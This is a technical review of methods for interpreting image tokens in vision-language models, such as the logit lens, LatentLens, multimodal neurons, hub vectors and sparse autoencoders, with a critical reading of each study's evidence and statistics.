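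The unreadable prefix worked about as well as the readable one. It scored higher on a standard set of captioned photographs (113.1 against 108.4 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions) and lower on a set with more varied styles (71.8 against 87.3). Later papers tend to cite ClipCap as evidence that image vectors can't be read at the input, but that holds only for the version with GPT-2 frozen. Freezing may not have been the cause, because the two versions also used different networks to make the prefix, and fine-tuning may have moved GPT-2's word vectors too.

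Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, using the LiMBeR model that joins BEIT, the image encoder trained without words, to a frozen GPT-J through a single matrix. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five text tokens nearest to each of the 196 image tokens and scored them with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture. The average score was 19.17, about the same as the 19.22 for random vectors. GPT-J's captions for the same pictures scored 23.62, so the image tokens must have contained the information in some form.

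They then looked for the place where it turns into words. In GPT-J, the feed-forward step of each layer computes

m = W_out · GELU(W_in · h)

The 16,384 numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector, taken from W_out, to the residual stream. Schwettmann and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its value Z at an image position by its influence on the score y of a noun in the caption:

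g = Z · ∂y/∂Z

The researchers put the fixed vectors of the top-scoring neurons through the unembedding matrix. One neuron in layer 14 was active on horses, and its vector decoded to "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the top-scoring neurons decoded mostly to dictionary words. The words from these neurons had a CLIPScore of 23.43 with the picture, compared with 21.74 when they shuffled which neurons went with which picture.

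Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Some drop was inevitable, because the score selects neurons that raise the probability of that noun. In all 12 categories tested, the selected neurons' activity also outlined the right object more accurately than the activity of random neurons from the same layers, which is better evidence that they respond to the picture. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) later ran a similar search in LLaVA.

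Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside the transformer and not in the projector. Their neuron results show that some translation happens in the transformer. The evidence about the projector is weaker because it relies on the words nearest to each image token, and this method can miss content when image tokens share a large offset. Also, unlike CLIP, BEIT was trained without text, so its image tokens were unlikely to resemble words.

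### Object patches in LLaVA-1.5

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues studied these questions in LLaVA-1.5. Before reading the image tokens, they checked where the information about an object is. They chose photographs with one small object of a given kind and kept those in which the model named the object, but no longer did when noise covered it. Then they replaced some image tokens with an average image token computed from 50,000 other pictures. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong after this replacement.

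| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of patches | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Most influential by gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

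The information is therefore concentrated around the object but extends beyond its own patches. Replacing only the object's patches left two-thirds of the descriptions correct, presumably because CLIP's layers had spread information to neighbouring patches. Replacing the few image tokens with very long vectors, which other researchers had suggested summarise the whole picture, had little effect.

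The sample seems to be about 40 pictures, not the 4,318 that passed the filters, because all the percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are rounded multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. The effect is large enough to be credible even with so few pictures, and it was even larger in a second model, LLaVA-Phi. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of replacement in three models, including newer ones from the InternVL family. It also found that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries, and that the replacement impairs locating an object more than naming it.

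Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer. In the later layers, patches of a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross"; they completed the first two as "sweater" and "diamond". Patches in a picture of a switch gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. In 170 photographs with larger objects, they measured the share of each object's patches whose top token was the object's name. The average was 23.7%, at about layer 26. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it was 6.5%.

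These percentages use the best layer for each picture, so any single layer chosen in advance would score the same or lower. The photographs are labelled with only 80 kinds of object, which makes the scoring strict. For example, a patch read as "sweater" on someone labelled "person" counts as a failure.

In other respects, such a list makes the method look better than it is. Its entries are mostly common nouns, many of them single text tokens, which are the easiest for either lens to return. The list does not test whether a reading captures a colour, an action or the relative position of two things. Checking whether a known name appears is also easier than correctly describing an unlabelled patch, where a person would have to decide which of the returned tokens to believe.

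Some readings had no connection with the model's answer. In a picture of several apples, number words that might have been a count appeared in the readings of background patches. When Neo and colleagues replaced those image tokens, the model's description stayed the same and the number words still appeared. The researchers suspect that the language model's own processing produces these words.

Finally, they blocked attention from the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, to the object's patches and their immediate neighbours. Blocking it in layers 1–10 had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15–24 lowered performance to 82% of normal, which suggests that the model mostly collects the object's identity after the image tokens have become more readable. Even with attention blocked in all layers, performance was 67% of normal, so a lot of the information must also reach the answer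 through other positions, such as the words of the question.

### Next words, attributes and relations

The logit lens computes the model's scores for the next text token, which LLaVA's training does not use at image positions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations* interprets this output as a distribution over words that describe the patch. Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked on image tokens at all.

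*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) shows how next-word prediction can hide what a patch contains. At layers 26–28, the logit lens labelled patches with commas, "a" and "in", which are plausible next tokens in a sentence but don't describe anything. After the researchers removed a component that text vectors share, the lens labelled the same patches "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck", so the visual content was already present. A patch's label therefore depends on what the researcher subtracts before applying the lens.

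The logit lens can return an object's attributes, but a single token can't express how things are connected. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that patches inside a plate read as "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. These separate words don't show that the white object is the plate.

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, illustrated the problem with a person in a green jacket. If a model wrongly answers that the person's hair is green, a method that searches the patches for "green" will find it on the jacket and count the answer as correct. They tested the logit-lens method on a benchmark of questions that often lead models to make things up. For each answer, the method took the highest probability assigned to the answer's tokens at any patch and layer, and treated a low value as a sign that the answer was invented. The table shows how well this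 and other methods separated right from wrong answers by Qwen2-VL-7B, measured by average precision, on which random guessing scores well above zero.

| Kind of question | Random | Logit lens | Model's own confidence | Words in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Comparison | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Relation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Action | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
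| Text in the image | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Count | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The logit lens performed close to chance on attributes, comparisons and relations. It did somewhat better on actions and on text in images, where answers often take several tokens, but worse than using the probability the model gave to its own answer.

The last column shows Phukan and colleagues' alternative, which compares image tokens with the middle-layer vectors of the answer's words. In a sentence about a jacket, the vector for "green" can hold information about the jacket. But part of the advantage may arise because the answer comes after the picture, so its vectors can already contain information copied from the patches. The researchers also chose the best pair of layers using other questions from the benchmark, though this seems to matter little. When they left the tested kind of question out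 of the selection in a second model, the results stayed similar for every kind except text in images.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Another limitation of the logit lens is that finding "dog" at layer 20 doesn't show whether the encoder and projector supplied that content or the language model added it. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to the embedding lens in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and applied it to image tokens as they enter the model.

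Fan and colleagues first grouped LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, putting two together if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9. About 40% of the tokens were nearly the same in every picture. Some of these were sinks, tokens with unusually high values either in CLIP or inside the language model. Sinks of the second kind receive a lot of attention whatever the picture shows. The nearest words to the two kinds were the fragments "igh" and "jav". A larger group, which they call dead tokens, made up about 30% of all image tokens. These received little attention, and their nearest words were also fragments or punctuation. The remaining 60% or so, which they call alive, were closer to the word vectors and differed from picture to picture.

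They removed each group at the input and ran LLaVA-1.5 on a range of benchmarks.

| Image tokens removed | General questions | Text in images | Locating objects | Avoiding invented content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Dead | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive as dead | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

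In the last row, a control, removing the same number of alive tokens lowered the score on general questions by only 1.5 points. An unchanged score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that the dead tokens were empty. Locating objects is a more sensitive test, where the model gained 3.7 points without the dead tokens and lost 5.5 without the alive ones.

Sinks are more controversial. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks from the vision encoder have untapped potential for visual reasoning. Fan and colleagues found that these sinks had cosine similarities above 0.99 across pictures, but two vectors that similar can still differ by up to 14% of their length, which can be a large difference because image-token vectors are long. The pruning results show that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need the sinks on these benchmarks, but another model might learn to use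 whatever information they carry.

The split may be specific to LLaVA. Fan and colleagues found it in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which use the same encoder, but report in their supplement that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL don't have these repetitive clusters. The 60% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to image tokens in general.

### Correct words at the input

Fan and colleagues also compared the two lenses on photographs with labelled objects. They counted an object as found if its name was among the five nearest entries for any image token. They found more objects with the embedding lens than with the logit lens in the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They take this as evidence that image tokens encode objects before the language model processes them.

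"Any image token" is a generous criterion. Five random picks from Vicuna's 32,000-token vocabulary for each of the 576 image tokens would include a given name about 9% of the time. At the input, only about 2% of the image tokens inside an object's box had its name among their five nearest words. If an object covers 50 patches and each has an independent 2% chance, the name will appear for at least one patch 64% of the time. The proportion of matching tokens inside the box rose over the first layers and levelled off at around 10% after layer 7.

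So the embedding lens finds correct words at the input, but for very few patches. The word "alive" can mislead, since most alive tokens don't have a correct object name either. Fan and colleagues identified alive tokens as those left after removing the repetitive groups. Pruning shows that the model uses these tokens, but it doesn't show that people can read them.

How readable image tokens are also depends on the language model. Krojer and colleagues trained projectors for three frozen language models and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five words nearest each image token fitted the picture. With the embedding lens, between 34% and 62% of image tokens passed when the language model was OLMo, but fewer than 20% when it was Qwen2. GPT-5 also accepted related ideas and things elsewhere in the picture, which helps explain why these figures are so much higher than 2%. The low result for Qwen2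 is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding of unrelated strings in a later Qwen model. The high result for OLMo shows that image tokens can be readable even when the language model is frozen, although ClipCap had suggested otherwise.

### Characters that fill one patch

To test how much one image token can hold, Fan and colleagues made 70 pictures in which a single object or piece of text fits exactly into one patch. They asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and number right. It could read "Fu" and "Jack", but often failed on strings such as "tT" that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. They conclude that a single alive token carries several attributes before it enters the language model.

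The test doesn't quite support that. The model answered after all its layers had run, so its answer doesn't show what the image token held at the input. The information may also have come from other patches, because in CLIP, every patch can affect the others.

A picture of the digit 9 makes the second problem concrete. The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* gives the nearest words to the digit's patch at several layers:

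| Layer | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 9, integer, 8 |
| 2 | 9, integer, 8 |
| 6 | 9, integer, nine |
| 10 | 9, number, nine |
| 16 | 9, nine, September |

This patch is readable from the start, and the layers add associations such as the ninth month. No colour word appears at any of these layers, yet the model correctly answered that the digit was green. The model still answered "green" when the researchers made the digit blue, but its answer changed to match when they changed the colour around the digit. It had been reporting the colour of the surroundings. The embedding lens correctly identified the digit but did not show how the model would answer the question about colour.

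### Skipping the visual computation

If image tokens were already in a form the language model could use, its layers wouldn't need to process them further. Fan and colleagues tested this by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with parts of that processing removed. In two versions, they disabled either the attention step or the feed-forward step at image positions but still let the text attend to the image. In the others, the image tokens skipped the first layers.

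| Version | General questions | Text in images | Locating objects | Avoiding invented content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention step | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward step | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
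| Entry at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

The labels of the second and third rows may be swapped. The table here follows the paper's main text, but the detailed scores in the appendix list the large drop in locating objects under the missing feed-forward step. The paper's discussion matches the main text, and locating objects plausibly requires patches to exchange information.

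Either way, one of the two steps accounts for 17 points on locating objects, and neither matters much for general questions. Kim and colleagues also removed attention between image tokens, but concluded that this processing is critical. Their results for a model of similar size are close to these, however. In their 7-billion-parameter version, scores fell by 1.5 points on general questions and 4.2 on questions about text and charts. The 3-billion version lost 15.7 and 16.7 points. Smaller language models may depend more on this processing, or the different benchmarks may account for some of the contrast.

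Fan and colleagues take the late-entry results to mean that image tokens match the middle layers of the language model, so injecting them there is enough. But the best results came from entry at layers 4 to 6 of 32, which is still early. By entry at layer 10, the average was below that of the normal model. The results support skipping the first few layers more than entering at the middle.

Their other argument for a match with the middle layers is that image tokens are much longer than word vectors at the input, and text vectors reach similar lengths only in later layers. When Fan and colleagues shrank the image tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more and the model understood pictures less well. They infer that the projector makes image tokens long so that the early layers change them less. However, the model had never trained on such short image tokens,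 and the layers' ordinary updates would be much larger than the tokens themselves, so it would probably have done worse even if its early layers were useful. Similar length is also weak evidence of a match, because two vectors of the same length can point in unrelated directions.

The late-entry models also provide evidence about where the words come from, because Fan and colleagues found almost the same small proportion of correct labels at every entry point. If the projector could do the early layers' work, image tokens entering at layer 10 should arrive with more correct labels than those entering at the bottom. The proportion of correct labels rose over the layers after entry, so even in these models most of the correct object names appeared only after the language model had begun to process the image tokens.

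## Reading image tokens by comparison with words in context

The embedding lens and the logit lens can describe image tokens only with single text tokens, and each uses the same fixed vectors at every layer. Phukan and colleagues got better results with the middle-layer vectors of words in the model's own answer, but those vectors may contain information copied from the picture. Krojer and colleagues avoided this problem with LatentLens, which compares image tokens with contextual vectors from text that the model processed without a picture. With LatentLens, most image tokens can be interpreted as soon as they enter the language model. This conflicts with the view that the model must first translate them into words, so it matters how LatentLens selects words and who judges whether they fit.

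### How LatentLens works

The researchers first run 2.99 million short phrases through the language model. The phrases come from Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people described individual regions. At each position in each phrase, the researchers take the contextual vector from eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save memory, they keep at most 20 vectors for each text token at each layer. The phrases contain 26,862 different text tokens, so they store at most about 540,000 vectors per layer.

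To read an image token with hidden vector h, LatentLens gives every stored vector the score

s(j, t, l) = cos(h, rⱼ,ₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

and returns the five highest, each with its phrase. For example, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks". The stored vector can come from any layer, so an image token at the input may match text from layer 16. If the matching text token is only a fragment, the phrase supplies the rest of the word, and "elf" becomes "belfry". Building the index takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model, but a search then takes only 29 milliseconds per picture.

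The words before a match often make the label more informative. In 50 matches already judged correct, the researchers found that these words improved the description in 64% of cases and misled in 8%. The words after the match provide no evidence, because a text token's vector can't draw on later positions. For example, one patch matched "colours" in a phrase about cherry tomatoes in multiple colours, "all in bluegreen boxes". The vector stored for "colours" may reflect the tomatoes, but it can't reflect the boxes because they are mentioned later.

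Even the preceding words come only from the closest match in the collection, and a phrase outside it may be closer to the image token. For 20 image tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on the matching phrases and kept those with the highest cosine similarity. The similarity rose for 17 of the 20. In one case, replacing a phrase about a "white and black peaked building" with "grand arched beige building" raised the cosine from 0.415 to 0.463. A reader who took "white and black" literally would have been wrong about what the vector most resembles.

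### Nine trained pairings and six released models

Krojer and colleagues trained their own models so that they could vary one part at a time. They paired three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They kept both parts frozen and trained only a three-layer projector, using pictures with captions that averaged 167 words. They also tested six released models with up to 72 billion parameters.

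GPT-5 judged the five words that a lens returned for a patch, using the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). An image token counted as legible if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words. The phrases were left out of the input because they led GPT-5 to find connections where there were none.

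The researchers labelled 1,020 of these cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. They report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.68. Together the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%:

κ = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.68

So GPT-5 applies the criteria much as the researchers do. This doesn't test whether the criteria themselves are sensible.

Averaged over all fifteen models and all layers tested, 68% of image tokens were legible with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% were legible in the lower layers of the nine trained pairings, but 60–80% were legible in the late layers of those with OLMo. With LatentLens, 60–85% were legible at every layer, including the input, in almost all of the pairings. Each of these percentages comes from 100 patches, so differences of about ten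 points may be noise.

Pictures of written words show why the logit lens does worse. On a patch with the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before it applies the unembedding matrix. It didn't help much, as four of the pairings show:

| Pairing | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption quality (1–10) |
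|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, yet its image tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images paired with text. The link to language must have come from the projector, which was trained on captions. By contrast, Schwettmann and colleagues found that for BEIT, another encoder trained without text, the nearest vocabulary entries matched the image no better than chance.

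GPT-4o rated the captions of the DINOv2 models at 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, and those of the other six models at 6.6 to 7.1. Yet with LLaMA3, DINOv2 had the more legible image tokens. Legibility by this measure therefore doesn't indicate how well a model describes pictures.

In the pairing of OLMo and CLIP, replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix left the share of legible image tokens at 72%, which is consistent with the success of the single matrix in LiMBeR and the first LLaVA. However, on average only 2.1 of the five nearest text tokens stayed the same. Retraining the original projector from a different random start preserved only 2.5 of the five, but the new words expressed similar concepts, so the general topic of a reading is more reliable than the particular word.

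Training the language model along with the projector raised the share of legible image tokens to about 78%. A fall would have been less surprising, because this training puts less pressure on image tokens to resemble text. Krojer and colleagues had considered both a rise and a fall plausible, and they suggest that the extra trainable weights act as a more flexible projector.

Results varied more across the six released models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The embedding lens reached 70% on Molmo-72B, far above its usual range. Krojer and colleagues attribute the Molmo results to an OLMo language model, but these two versions of Molmo are built on Qwen2. In the controlled pairings, Qwen2 had the least legible image tokens under the embedding lens, so the choice of language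 model can't fully explain the Molmo results, and Molmo's training may matter more.

### Why image tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also records which layer each matching text vector came from. In most pairings, image tokens at the input were closest to text from layers 8 to 16 rather than the first layers, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most neighbours of the input tokens came from layer 8. From that layer on, image tokens tended to match text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer.

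An image token has already gained context in the encoder, as a text token does over the first few layers of the language model, so it makes sense that it looks more like a word in context than an isolated word. Krojer and colleagues infer that the projector learns to match meaning in context rather than vocabulary entries. This would help explain why the embedding lens finds so few correct words at the input. It also fits Fan and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 does no worse when image tokens skip the first few layers.

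As further support, Krojer and colleagues show that image tokens change little after the input. With the language model frozen, an image token's cosine similarity to its input vector often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while a text token's often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. But small changes after the input can't explain the tokens' positions at the input. The changes may also be small only because the vectors are long, as Fan and colleagues argued for LLaVA-1.5. In Krojer and colleagues' models, image tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens.

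The two observations may be connected. If the early layers can barely alter an image token, the projector has to supply it in a form the middle layers can use. Neither group tested this directly.

Checkpoints from the training of one projector suggest that image tokens can resemble text at the input and still become illegible in deeper layers. After 1,000 of 12,000 steps, 67% of image tokens were legible in the first two layers tested but only 17% in the deeper ones. The language model was frozen, so its layers were turning vectors that resembled suitable words into vectors that didn't. By step 6,000, about 75% were legible throughout.

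The exact layer numbers need some caution, because the index contains only eight layers and omits the input. When the best match is layer 8, layer 6 or layer 11 might fit better, and the search never compares an image token with the plain rows of the embedding table. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a released model whose language model also learned from images, the input tokens matched layer 4 of 28, well before the middle.

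A shared offset could also produce a preference for one layer. If the text vectors from layer 16 have a large average that points the same way as the average image token, the closest text vectors will come from layer 16 for almost every patch, whatever the patch shows. The constant match between Qwen2 with SigLIP and layer 16 is consistent with this. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few oversized dimensions dominated the cosines and found no systematic evidence of it, but an offset can be spread over thousands of dimensions.

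### Hub vectors that match every picture

The low scores for LLaVA-NeXT-34B arose partly because LatentLens missed readable information in the image tokens. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) reran LatentLens on four models with the same GPT-5 judge. Their own verbalization lens, which uses the attention heads that read written words in pictures, scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They also found blank tokens among the nearest neighbours, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and had to filter them out.

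In a November 2026 addition to their paper, Krojer and colleagues explained that in three of the released models, a few contextual vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Such vectors are called hubs, and they are a known problem when searching in spaces with many dimensions.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define Nₖ(x) as the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of Nₖ(x) is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours, but some points can have much higher counts. The researchers drew 10,000 points at random, set k to 5 and measured the skewness of the counts, which is 0 if they are symmetric and large if a few points have very high counts. The skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100.

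Hubs arise because distances become nearly equal as dimensions are added. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with random points in 300 dimensions, each coordinate drawn from a standard bell curve. Most distances are around 25, and none is below 20. The average squared distance from a point x to the others is

‖x‖² + 300

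For a typical point, ‖x‖² is also about 300, so the average squared distance is about 600. For a point slightly nearer the centre, with ‖x‖² = 250, the average is 550. Its individual squared distances vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 40, so a reduction of 50 makes it closer than most other points to a great many points. It becomes their neighbour even though it has nothing in particular in common with them.

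LatentLens uses cosine similarity, for which the problem depends on where the cloud of vectors lies. In Radovanović and colleagues' experiments, cosine similarity didn't produce the usual hubs when the data was bell-shaped. A likely reason is that every direction from the centre of such a cloud is equally common, so no point has an advantage. If all the image tokens share a large offset, directions are no longer equally common, and the text vector that points most nearly along the offset scores highest. The fragment "ing" scored highest in the earlier toy example for this reason.

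Krojer and colleagues removed the hubs by standardising each dimension i:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The average μ and the standard deviation σ were computed separately for image tokens and text vectors, using other inputs. Subtracting μ centres each group, and dividing by σ stops dimensions with large values from dominating the cosine. With the same judge and pictures, the legible share in Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers.

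This correction strengthens the case that image tokens can be read in larger models, but it weakens the comparison between lenses. The embedding lens also relies on cosine similarity, and the update gives no standardised scores for it. Some of the unrelated strings that Kim and colleagues found nearest to image tokens, such as "_status", could be hubs too. Until someone corrects both methods in the same way, it's unclear how much of the gap between 68% and 32% comes from using words in context. The update also doesn't repeat the comparison of layers, which hubs could have distorted.

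The logit lens has hubs of another kind. Nielsen and colleagues studied five text models and found that the dot product with the unembedding matrix favours frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. In each model, at least one token was among the ten most probable for over 10,000 of 50,000 text fragments. These hubs are useful for predicting text. On one dataset, the model Pythia's predictions were correct 39% of the time when the predicted token was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hubs are useless as labels for image patches, and they may be why the logit lens so often returns commas and articles there. Nielsen and colleagues had already recommended correcting for hubs in comparisons by cosine or distance in early 2025.

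### From an accepted word to the content of a vector

A match that GPT-5 accepts doesn't establish that the vector encodes the word. The test is lenient, since one suitable word in five is enough. If the judge accepted a random word 9% of the time, five random words would make a token count as legible in

1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%

of cases. The instructions also let it accept as abstract "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context".

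Across ten models, 65% of the accepted words were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global. The most common concrete words were colours, led by "black", "white" and "gray", and the most common abstract ones were "foreground" and "background". If these proportions applied to image tokens, 68% of tokens would still have an accepted word, but only about 44% would have a word for something in the box. The true share is probably higher, because a token with several accepted words counts if any one of them is concrete, but the paper doesn't report it.

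One way to measure how often the judge accepts words unrelated to the patch is to keep the five words and change the picture, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did for neurons. Krojer and colleagues report no such control, but two results in their appendix partly address the question. In one, LatentLens scored about 12% after only 100 training steps, a score they describe as near-random, so the judge doesn't accept just any words.

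With a projector trained for a task that needs almost no language, answering "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object is, the legible share was still about 38%. The accepted words were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these may be correct descriptions, but a handful of words that say little about any particular picture can produce a score of 38%. The 72% for the same pairing trained on captions should therefore be compared with 38%, not zero.

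The results for smaller collections support the same conclusion. The average for three pairings fell only from 71.6% to 67.3% with a hundredth of the stored vectors, and to 58.4% with a thousandth, a few thousand vectors at most. Krojer and colleagues conclude that a small collection makes descriptions less precise without changing whether a token is legible. This is plausible, but it also means that a coarse description is usually enough for a token to count as legible.

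LatentLens is also limited to words from Visual Genome captions, which describe everyday objects and scenes. It therefore can't return the code fragments that fill some of the other lenses' lists, and it completes partial words. This gives it an advantage even when a match is accidental, but it had the same advantage at step 100, when it scored 12%, so this is unlikely to explain most of its lead. Restricting the embedding lens to the 26,862 tokens in the captions would be a fairer comparison. The captions also affect what image tokens seem to contain. Nearly half of the matching words were nouns, and fewer than 1% described shape or texture, which may reflect how people write captions more than what the vectors contain.

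If Fan and colleagues are right that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens carry no image-specific content, at most about 60% can have labels specific to the picture. LatentLens scored 55–62% on this model and Qwen2-VL-7B. Either almost all of the other 60% are legible, or the judge accepted generic words for some of the repetitive 40%, or the repetitive tokens hold more content than Fan and colleagues thought. Separate scores for each kind of token would help to decide between these explanations.

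The exact-label test that Fan and colleagues used is too strict, because it rejects "fur" as a reading of a patch of a dog's ear. GPT-5's test can be too lenient and accept "background" for such a patch.

Judging by the cosines, a label captures only part of an image token's vector. At layer 16, the best matches in several pairings fell into two groups, with cosines of about 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. At a cosine of 0.4, only 16% of the image token's squared length lies along the matching text vector. The rest could encode position, texture, other objects or nothing useful. LatentLens returns five neighbours for matches in either group, without indicating that a match at 0.15 may be meaningless.

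Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the model uses the information that LatentLens finds in image tokens. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the matches influence the model's behaviour, their short answer was "we don't". They had tried deleting 30% of the image tokens, either legible or illegible ones, using cosine similarity as a proxy for legibility. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

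Krojer and colleagues make a bolder claim in their lay summary for the conference, where they write that their hypothesis that a language model can make sense of images only by translating them into meaningful words "proved correct". The experiments show that image tokens resemble words in context, but they don't test whether the model could understand pictures without that resemblance. In the paper, Krojer and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, which is to push an image token towards a different neighbour and see whether the model's caption or answer changes.

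## Splitting image and text vectors into learned components

The lenses described so far start from a fixed list of words and find the ones that best match an image token. A decomposition instead starts from the vectors and searches for a limited set of directions or regions that can account for many thousands of them. Someone then names each of these units by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A unit can therefore stand for something like "lower right corner of the picture", which has no vocabulary entry. However, the researcher has to choose the number of units in advance, and a name can be misleading if the few examples behind it don't represent everything else that activates the unit.

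Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues built dictionaries of this kind for one word at a time in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024). They collected a captioning model's vectors across many pictures, at the position where it produced a given word, such as "dog", and split these vectors into 20 directions. They named each direction from the five pictures that activated it most and the words the unembedding matrix scored highest for it. These vectors come from text positions, so they show the information the model had extracted from the picture by then, not what any one image token contains.

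### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much larger dictionary and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of its entries, called features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation, eᵢ and cᵢ determine when it becomes active, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

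‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over many vectors. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second charges for every active feature, so the network uses only a few at a time. Other versions drop the charge and keep only the k largest activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on vectors from the model's middle layer, using only text. Some features also responded to images. For example, a feature that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on photographs of it. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how many features respond to both text and images. It also can't show at which layer this begins, because it covers only one.

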